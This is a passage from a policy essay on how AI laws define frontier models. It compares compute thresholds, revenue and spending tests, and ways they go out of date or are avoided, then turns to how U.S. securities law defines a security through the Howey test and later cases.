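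A company that does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, must instead use a third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of the figure for the company that does know. So two companies could each use 10^25 FLOP to change the same model, and only the one that did not know the original total would become responsible for it as a new developer, with the full set of systemic-risk duties. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep these totals private, and Heim observes that fewer developers now publish them.

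SB 53 instead defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on a model. On a natural reading, a firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not use that compute itself.

### The case for counting compute

Heim makes the fullest case for compute thresholds in a paper he later expanded with Leonie Koessler and in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which he co-wrote. He argues in both that compute is the best first measure available, though flawed.

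The case for compute thresholds starts from scaling laws, the finding that models make fewer errors, in a fairly regular way, as training compute grows. Practical abilities grow less smoothly. GPT-3 models, for instance, could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. If nobody can predict which ability will appear next, it makes sense to look hardest at the models trained with the most compute. The link between compute and ability is only a correlation, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, limits it to models of a given type. A protein-design model and a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute can have very different risks.

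The best argument for compute thresholds is probably that developers know their compute budget before training starts, and some duties have to apply by then. For example, a developer needs strong security from the first day because a thief could copy a half-trained model before the safety tests.

Compute thresholds are also hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a worse model. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, lack this protection, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills while keeping most of its other abilities. Heim's argument assumes that training methods stay the same. He acknowledges that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so governments may have to adjust the threshold.

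Outsiders can also check the compute figure. Cloud companies that rent out computing power already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could confirm a very large training run without learning anything about the model's design. This helps less when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company has billing records.

A high compute threshold also spares universities and most start-ups without a special exemption, because they cannot afford to reach it. Heim assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and called that optimistic. At this price and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $126 million, not counting staff or experiments. The threshold spares fewer developers as chips get cheaper, though Heim thought in 2024 that chip prices were changing more slowly than spending or training methods.

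Heim wants compute to trigger closer examination, so that governments know about powerful models and can act if one turns out to be dangerous. He leaves harms such as unfair hiring to other laws. California's law is fairly close to this, because passing 10^26 alone brings only modest duties. The EU's law is further away, because passing 10^25 brings all the systemic-risk duties, and a developer that disputes the classification must comply while the Commission decides.

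A threshold used as a first filter also misses models that fall below it. MegaSyn, a small model for designing drugs, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers reversed its goal. These included known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. The EU can individually designate general-purpose models below its threshold, but neither its threshold nor California's covers a specialised model like this one.

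### The $500 million line

SB 53 combines compute with company size. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for the public, and regularly tell the state about dangers from models it uses only internally.

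The revenue test exists because legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They conceded that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. But revenue matters only once a company has passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so the companies the test spares are not small in any ordinary sense. A start-up could raise a billion dollars from investors, spend much of it on a single training run, and still have only the light duties because it sold almost nothing that year.

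New York's original test would have covered this start-up. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed, covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. It exempted universities doing academic research. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, which California's law did not do explicitly.

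An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the resulting definitions, including that of a frontier model, which now follows California's. Companies benefit from having the same test in both states, but a company's revenue is a less direct measure than its compute spending of how much it engages in the activity the law is meant to address.

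A revenue threshold is easy to apply because companies already calculate their revenue, and nobody has to decide whether discarded training data counts. It has the same weaknesses as any test based on accounts. It uses the previous year's figures, so a company whose sales rise sharply in February still counts as small until the following January. A corporate group could also avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

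SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its "affiliates", meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. This stops a large company from avoiding the revenue threshold simply by developing its model through a small subsidiary. It does less about partnerships, which are common in the AI industry. If a large technology company holds a minority stake in an AI developer and supplies its chips, but does not control it, the two companies' revenues are counted separately. The law does not define control, so a court might have to decide whether supplying all of a start-up's computing power amounts to control.

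### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the developer's size alone to determine whether the law applies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they say the test could use spending on compute instead. They leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other laws.

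Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. American law approves drugs one at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a pill leaves the factory will not usually make that pill more dangerous. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law supervises the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because hundreds of millions of people may depend on one company's systems, which the company keeps changing and attackers keep probing.

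Some dangers do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. A developer might own a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model that knows a good deal about them, which are dangerous only when they work together. The weaker model could fall well below any compute threshold. Duties on the company can cover all of these dangers, but duties tied to a particular model would miss most of them.

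Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based test to age slowly, since the list of companies at the frontier changes less often than the models do, and they think legislators without technical training can follow it. These points seem right, but SB 53 shows that a law can get much of the benefit of a company-based test while keeping a compute threshold. It requires a large developer's plan to cover cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use as well as the properties of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such a mixture, in which a model brings the company under the law and the duties then cover the whole company.

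A spending test also needs definitions, because someone has to decide which spending counts. The sample wording refers to training models, "particularly deep neural networks", on broad data, with the aim of matching or exceeding typical human reasoning. The company-size test therefore includes a definition of AI by technique and capability. A large AI developer would have little reason to dispute that definition, because its whole business fits, but a carmaker that spends $1.2 billion on self-driving software might dispute it.

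The hardest objection concerns strong models from developers that spend little. If distillation lets a company build a dangerous model for $50 million, both the $1 billion spending threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard sparing small companies as an advantage, because regulators have few experts and should use them where the risk is greatest. Whether they are right depends on how long the most dangerous abilities stay expensive, because the case for covering only the largest companies weakens as others become able to copy those abilities cheaply.

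Foreign developers raise a more practical problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was among those that soon adopted the reasoning method OpenAI introduced in 2024. A regulator in New York or California would struggle to check what such a company spends on research, particularly if government support or a parent company's money is involved. Checking its training compute would be about as hard unless the owner of the chips cooperated. The EU requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the market, which at least gives regulators someone to deal with, though open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

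Companies could also divide their spending. The sample wording covers "an individual or entity", so three sister companies could each spend $400 million and stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that regulation may need to cover closely related groups, and a rule like California's on affiliates would include sister companies. A developer could still stay below the threshold by buying research from an independent contractor, unless the law also counted that spending.

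The US executive branch is considering a similar approach for AI, using a self-regulatory organisation. This is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision, like the one stockbrokers have. In the version described by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, every frontier AI developer would have to obey the body's rules, so Congress or the agency would still need to define a frontier developer.

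## Do compute thresholds resist evasion and obsolescence?

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers spend more on training every year, so more models exceed it. They also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so models the law was meant to cover fall below it. Raising the threshold to keep the number of covered models small means missing more of the efficient ones, while lowering it to catch them also covers many models that raise no concern. Evasion is a separate problem because it requires a developer who wants to stay outside the law.

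### How many models pass the thresholds

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the compute behind AI models, had identified 33 public models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had found around 20 in the same database at the end of 2024. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude figure speculative.

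Outsiders have to estimate training compute because companies rarely publish it. Where Epoch knows too little about a model's chips or data, it works backwards from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model listed at 1.5 × 10^25 might be on either side of the EU's threshold of 10^25, and Epoch named 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but might be above it. Developers know their own totals, so this uncertainty is a problem for whoever has to check them.

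Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that the sizes of the other models relative to the largest will follow the same pattern as in the past. If current trends continue, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In a scenario where AI disappoints investors, spending on the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the frontier, 61 models still pass 10^26 by 2030, compared with 528 in a boom.

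These numbers are probably too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and its coverage is less complete well below the frontier, where 10^26 will be by 2030. In 2025 it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts each large training run once. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the projection counts them as one model, but a law could treat them as two. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a separate forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

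Whether 235 models above the threshold would be a failure depends on the law's purpose. Maldonado, of the Center for Data Innovation, thinks it would. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, she describes over-inclusion as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Her conclusion follows if the law is meant for the few most advanced models of the day, but not if it is meant for all models above some level of danger. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will rank lower among its contemporaries than one trained with 10^26 in 2025, but it will probably be more capable, and its lower rank won't make it safer.

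For some duties, a regulator's workload depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models. California requires a large developer to have one plan covering catastrophic risk, however many models it trains. Most EU duties apply to each model separately, so 300 models above 10^25 operations would create far more work for EU regulators than for California's.

### The same ability for less compute

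Researchers express the improvement in training methods as a yearly factor. At a factor of three, a developer needs a third as much compute as a year earlier to train an equally capable model. Nobody knows the factor well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell. Its estimate is 60 using a weighted average of the levels and 16 using the median. MIRI, a research institute, wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and a high figure helps its case for acting soon.

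The most useful recent estimate is Anson Ho's in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which puts the factor at around ten a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between two and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because the databases are small, companies hide their compute, and developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure ability. Ho also reports a criticism that one of his own papers assumed every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

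The spread matters a great deal for a compute threshold. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can give an amateur real help in making a chemical weapon. The table shows how much compute a later developer would need to train an equally capable model.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
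| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At all of these rates, the American state laws would fail within a year to cover a model as dangerous as those they first covered. The same would happen to the EU's threshold after seven months to three years. At Ho's best guess, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 after two years to keep covering the same ability. Epoch's databases already contain hundreds of models above 10^23.

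*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute thresholds would become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. By a rough calculation, a single data-centre chip running for a year at 40% of 2 × 10^15 operations per second performs about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, four thousand times fewer than a threshold of 10^26. If better training methods cut the compute needed by a factor of ten each year, they would close that gap in under four years. At a factor of two, it would take twelve.

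However, there is good reason to doubt that the trend runs that far down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on how much compute each improvement in training saves at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If the savings grow with scale, then much of what researchers have measured as steady progress came from larger runs that could take advantage of a few big improvements, and someone with a small cluster benefits less from them. The paper attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that developers made years ago, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on.

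This is only weakly reassuring, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions about runs of 10^23 rely on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress. Small developers can benefit from better data too, so a scale effect does little to protect a threshold from this kind of progress. He cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's performance after training with 3% of the compute.

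### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A compute threshold separates stronger models from weaker ones only if stronger models usually take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

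The explanation is a change in how developers train models. Most language models used to get about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found post-training methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs as well as an older model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI had no time to apply the methods at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller model.

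It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's 2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, a low-precision estimate from benchmark scores, which would place both models below the American thresholds. But in its article on GPT-5, Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have used only slightly less compute than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of. OpenAI could settle the matter from its own records. Whatever the exact totals, a threshold between them would have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and left out GPT-5.

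Epoch expected this to be temporary. It reasoned that developers could expand post-training with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total, and that after that they would have to increase total compute again. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Over the long run, the link between compute and ability has held. But a threshold has to work for particular models in a particular year, and in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute.

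### Building on a model that already exists

Pistillo and Villalobos list four ordinary techniques that raise a model's abilities while adding little or nothing to its compute total, and propose a change in the law for each. Developers can use these techniques without intending to evade the law. The paper was written while President Biden's executive order was still in force, but most of the analysis applies to any compute threshold.

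Fine-tuning is the simplest way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then train it further on general data with another 5 × 10^25. Neither run reaches 10^26, though a single run of the same total size would. The order did not specify whether to add the two runs together. Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning once it passed 15% of the original compute, because the experiments they reviewed showed a measurable gain in performance at about that point. California's later law counts all of the developer's own fine-tuning, which closes this gap for developers that improve their own models.

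The gap remains when one company builds on another's model. The technical report on *Thomson* (2026), a family of language models made by further training of existing models, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model and concludes that the EU's systemic-risk duties do not apply. Additional pre-training and a round of reinforcement learning account for 85% of that total, so the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the original model. This is legitimate because European rules make a company that modifies someone else's model responsible only for large changes.

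Distillation is harder to deal with because the compute that matters was used to train a different model. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two similar methods as "model reuse". They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and suggest that regulators adjust their counts for this. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in force.

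Model expansion means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20% to 76%. An expanded model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP would then be equivalent to one trained from scratch with between 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

These proposals give ranges such as "up to ten times", but a legal threshold needs one number. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that nobody designed for this purpose. A developer could reasonably argue that its own distillation saved only a factor of two. To answer, the regulator would have to measure the model's abilities, and would lose most of the advantage of using compute, which is that people can count it without arguing. It would be simpler for the law to name distilled models directly, as New York tried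 to do.

### What New York deleted

The original RAISE Act had a clause covering distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million. Another clause excluded any other model whose training compute cost less than $100 million, even if training used more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both clauses with California's wording.

The two clauses dealt with opposite kinds of obsolescence. The distillation wording kept efficient copies of frontier models inside the law, and the cost floor kept cheap models out as computing prices fell. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that California's vetoed 2024 bill had used a similar pair of devices one after the other. It first used a test of ability to account for better training methods, then replaced it with a cost floor to account for cheaper computing.

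The cost floor would have started to matter quickly. At the rental price Heim assumed in 2024, 10^26 FLOP cost about $126 million. Epoch finds that buyers of AI chips have been getting 49% more performance per dollar each year. If rental prices followed the same trend, the same run would cost about $85 million after one year and $57 million after two, and New York's law would no longer cover it. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the model is still dangerous when it is cheap to train. If anything, a low price is worrying because more people can afford to train the model.

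Deleting the floor is therefore easier to defend than deleting the distillation clause. New York's revenue threshold already spares small companies, and the floor would have excluded models for a reason unrelated to risk. The distillation clause addressed the most obvious gap in a compute threshold with a test that a developer could apply from its own records. It was flawed, because a developer that learns from a rival's published answers may not know how much compute the rival used, and the $5 million figure would have become outdated like any other. Illinois also follows California, whose law does not mention distillation, so the three state laws now have the same gap.

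### Compute spent on answering

Unlike the other techniques, inference adds no training compute. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of compute on each answer can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference can make up for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold cut.

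By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if each answer cost a thousand times the normal amount. A company could hardly serve millions of customers at that cost, but someone who needs help with one dangerous project might pay it. Epoch also finds that the cost of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the task. A thousandfold premium would disappear in about a year at the faster rate and in a little over three at the slower one.

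*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's non-statutory code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It leaves out the American state laws, but their thresholds also ignore inference, since they count training and later modifications. A developer above the EU's threshold still has to report serious incidents after release, but no amount of inference can bring a model under the law in the first place.

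Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the compute count take inference into account, but they do not explain clearly how. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, while its inference compute depends on a setting that the developer, a customer or anyone running a downloaded copy can change from one question to the next. Regulators might judge a model at the highest setting its developer offers. That would work for a company that sells access to its model, but not for a model that anyone can download.

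Regulators could instead place duties on whoever runs the model. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. Ansari found none adequate against a government that ran the model itself and wanted to defeat the controls. Inference also consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, whereas a training run is one long job for one large customer. Checking these requests means looking at what people ask, which raises privacy problems that counting chips in a data centre does not.

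### Older limits on computing power

The US government has set numerical limits on computing power before, in the supercomputer export controls of the 1990s, which were measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials raised the limit more than four-hundredfold between 1991 and January 2001, nearly doubling it every year. The increases dealt with over-inclusion fairly well, since without them the controls would have come to cover ordinary office computers. They could not stop buyers from linking many uncontrolled machines together, because MTOPS measured one machine at a time.

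AI thresholds have not been raised the way supercomputer thresholds were. Biden's 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and five times the compute used to train Grok 4 would be 2.5 × 10^27. American states have kept Biden's figure, and the EU has kept 10^25. If the supercomputer record is a guide, they will have to raise their thresholds repeatedly to limit the number of models covered, and each increase will exclude more models that have become dangerous through better methods.

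The 2022 limits on AI chips are a better guide to evasion. The Commerce Department's October rule restricted sales of a chip to China only if it reached thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The company then sold the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600. The H800 was a similar version of its newer H100. The A800 and H800 were lawful, and the government knew about them.

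They were also good enough for the work the rule was meant to hinder, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed from the test and relied on total processing performance. It also limited performance relative to chip size, so that makers could not avoid the rule by selling smaller chips. The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then released the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it well suited to inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

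The weak point in the 2022 rule was that it covered only chips with both of two properties. Nvidia had to change only one, and it chose the one its customers could most easily do without. California's vetoed bill also required two conditions to be met, a compute threshold and a cost floor, and SB 53's heavier duties require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

AI developers have some incentive to stay under a compute threshold, but a much weaker one than Nvidia had, because Nvidia stood to lose a large market altogether. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, thinks a threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold". In California, a developer that passes 10^26 has to publish some facts and report incidents, and stopping short could leave it with a worse model. The EU's duties are heavier, so the incentive there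 is stronger. Developers also have commercial reasons to make efficient models, which are cheaper to train and run, so an outsider could rarely tell whether the law had played any part. DeepSeek-V3 is not on Epoch's list of models above 10^25, but American chip limits explain that better than European law does.

Obsolescence is a larger worry for compute thresholds than evasion. Enforcement can deter developers from deliberately avoiding a threshold, and an anti-avoidance clause can cover arrangements made only to avoid it. Neither helps when the whole industry can train more capable models with less compute.

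### How exact does a first filter have to be?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because good evidence links the measurement to the harm, as with low birth weight in infants. But compute is an unreliable guide to an AI model's ability, because better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without more compute. Ability is in turn an unreliable guide to risk, which also depends on the model's training data, how people use it and what its developer did to make it safe.

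Cohere supports the first point by comparing models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion, and small models on a public leaderboard often matched or beat large ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because parameters are not training compute, and training a small model on enough text can take a great deal of compute. Falcon also came out seven months earlier. The comparison shows that methods improve quickly, which is a reason to revise a threshold, but it does not show that compute is a poor guide to the capabilities of models of the same date and type. Cohere also had a commercial interest, as a developer that might have to comply.

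The paper also argued that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would neglect harms that were already happening. In July 2024 this was true of the 10^26 threshold but not of the EU's 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed. Models have since passed 10^26 as well.

The usual reply, from Heim and others, is that a threshold is only a first filter. It picks out models for closer review, and their treatment depends on that review. Ansari similarly calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. This is a good answer to over-inclusion, because picking out a harmless model leads only to some paperwork and an evaluation, and a regulator can tolerate a fair number of such cases.

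Using the threshold as a first filter is a poor answer to under-inclusion, because nobody looks more closely at a model that the filter missed. Medical screening has the same problem, so doctors set the first test to catch nearly everyone who might be ill and accept many false alarms. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations does the opposite, because its supporters set it high to spare most developers. It produces few false alarms but will miss more dangerous models each year as methods improve. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to the American thresholds today than when she made it, although the figures she called too high to matter now cover real models.

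A compute threshold that misses some models can still be acceptable if the law has another way to reach them. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using that power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The power covers only general-purpose models, so the case depends on first showing that ESM3 is one. In California, New York and Illinois, nobody can designate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whatever it turns out to be able to do.

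## How does securities law define a security by economic substance?

Securities law defines a security by combining a list of familiar investments with a catch-all, the phrase "investment contract", which has been in the statute since 1933. The definition contains no number that needs regular revision. Securities law has lasted far longer than any compute threshold, even though people in finance constantly invent new products and often have an incentive to keep them outside it.

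Congress passed two Acts after the 1929 stock market crash, and both use this definition with small differences in wording. The Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who offers a security to the public to register it first and disclose facts about the business behind it, unless an exemption applies. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulates trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both Acts. Both also prohibit fraud. A company that sells an unregistered security may have to give buyers their money back, so sellers have often argued that what they sold was not a security.

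The 1933 list names stocks, bonds, notes and more specialised documents, such as fractional interests in oil and gas rights. It also includes investment contracts and anything "commonly known as a 'security'". Because the list names bonds, a company that issues an ordinary bond knows that the law covers it. But a list alone would have encouraged sellers to avoid the law by devising documents with new names. In an interpretation of the law for crypto assets, the SEC (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's view that "a more determinate definition" would let sellers escape by creating new instruments.

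Congress took the phrase "investment contract" from state "blue sky" laws and never defined it. According to *Howey vs. Risk Capital*, the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the state rules, Kansas passed the first such law in 1911, against schemes with no more basis than "so many feet of 'blue sky'". State courts read "investment contract" broadly. In a New Jersey case from 1932, investors paid $175 for breeding rabbits, which they leased back to the seller for a promised $56 a year. In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the federal definition of a security to oil leases, which the definition did not list. Buyers wanted the leases because the sellers had promised to drill a test well nearby.

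### The orange groves

The test courts still use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company grew citrus fruit in Lake County, Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the rest to the public in small plots. A sister company offered to look after the trees. Many buyers were guests at the company's resort hotel, and most were business and professional people from other states who knew nothing about growing oranges. Salespeople told them profits had reached 20% in the latest season and that they could expect 10% a year over ten years.

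Each buyer received a deed to a strip of land, where an acre was a single row of 48 trees. Of the 42 people who bought between February 1941 and May 1943, 31 bought less than five acres, and those 31 averaged 1.33 acres each. There were no fences between the plots. The service contract usually ran for ten years, and the buyer could not cancel it. It gave the service company full possession of the land, so owners needed permission to go in and sell their own fruit. The company pooled the crop and paid each owner a share of the net profits.

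The SEC asked a court to stop the sales because the company had not registered them. Howey replied that it sold land, with full title, and that a separate company sold farming services. Buyers did not have to purchase both. At least seven competing firms looked after groves in the area, and 15% of the acreage sold had no contract with Howey's service company.

The trial judge accepted this, and so did the Fifth Circuit in *Securities & Exchange Com'n v. WJ Howey Co* (1945). The appeals judges distinguished the groves from earlier cases in which the thing sold was worthless unless the promoter's venture succeeded, because an orange grove had value of its own. They also pointed out that many farm owners hire someone to run their farms. If hiring a manager turned a property purchase into a securities purchase, they reasoned, the law would cover a huge number of ordinary sales.

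The Supreme Court reversed the decision with one dissent. It reasoned that Congress had borrowed a term whose meaning was already settled in state cases. The test it drew from those cases was whether people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits "solely from the efforts of others". The Court found that the plots were too small to be worth farming separately and that the buyers had no wish to farm them. The buyers were putting money into one large citrus business, and the deeds were a convenient way to work out each person's share. The Court called the transfer of land "purely incidental".

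The ruling also held that a scheme could be an investment contract even if it was not speculative and even if the buyer received something of value. The fact that some buyers had declined the service contract did not matter, because the Act covers offers as well as sales.

Justice Frankfurter dissented, mainly because two lower courts had found that the land sales and the service contracts were separate. He added that this arrangement was not evasive just because other people had used similar ones to evade the Act. The dates support this second point, because Howey had been selling groves for more than twenty years and the service company dated from 1932, the year before the Act. Howey could hardly have designed the business to evade a law that did not exist. But the Act's purpose was to make sellers disclose the information buyers needed, and these buyers needed the same information about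 the company whatever its motives were.

### What each part of the test excludes

The requirement that people invest money excludes those who give up nothing for their interest. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that a compulsory pension plan paid for entirely by employers was not an investment contract. The worker had taken a job to earn a living and had not chosen to put money into the plan.

The second requirement, a common enterprise, addresses the appeals court's concern about managed property. Someone who buys a flat and pays an agent to find tenants depends on the agent's work but has not normally joined a business with anyone else. The buyers in Howey had joined one, because the company pooled their fruit under its own name.

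The profit requirement excludes things people buy to use. Someone who buys a house mainly to live in it is not buying a security, even if they hope its price will rise.

The last element excludes people who run the business themselves, such as a partner who works in the shop. Read literally, the word "solely" would have let promoters evade the test by requiring buyers to do a little work. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit asked instead whether the efforts of others were "the undeniably significant ones", in a case about a scheme in which people paid for self-improvement courses and earned commissions by bringing in new customers. The Supreme Court has never formally dropped "solely", but the SEC leaves the word out of its own statement of the test and adds that clerical and administrative work by others does not count.

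### An apartment block and a payphone

Co-op City is a subsidised housing development in New York with about 50,000 residents. To get an apartment, a family had to buy 18 shares of "stock" for each room at $25 a share, or $1,800 for four rooms. The shares were tied to the apartment. Residents could not use them as collateral for a loan, and anyone who left had to offer them back at the original price.

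Monthly charges rose from an estimated average of $23.02 a room in 1965 to $39.68 in 1974 as building costs increased. Fifty-seven residents sued under federal securities law on behalf of all 15,372 households, alleging that the developers had misled them about who would pay for such increases. An appeals court let them proceed because the statute lists "stock" as a security. It also found three sources of profit: the low rent, the tax deductions for mortgage interest, and the income from shops on the site.

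In *United Housing Foundation, Inc. v. Forman* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. The shares had none of the usual features of stock, and people had bought them to get a home. The Court reasoned that the low rent was no more a return on an investment than food stamps are. It thought any income from the shops was too small and uncertain to matter, and noted that the developers had never mentioned it to buyers.

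Looking at economic substance therefore narrowed the law in this case. The residents had no federal securities claim even if the developers had deceived them, because they would have been deceived as tenants. The Court did not decide how to treat something people buy both to use and to make money, such as a holiday flat that comes with a rental scheme.

The payphone case had the opposite outcome. ETS Payphones sold phones to the public for about $7,000 each and leased them back for $82 a month, a return of 14% a year. It chose the sites, installed and repaired the phones, and collected the coins. About 10,000 people invested $300 million. The phones did not earn enough to cover the lease payments, so the company paid existing investors with money from new ones until it filed for bankruptcy in September 2000.

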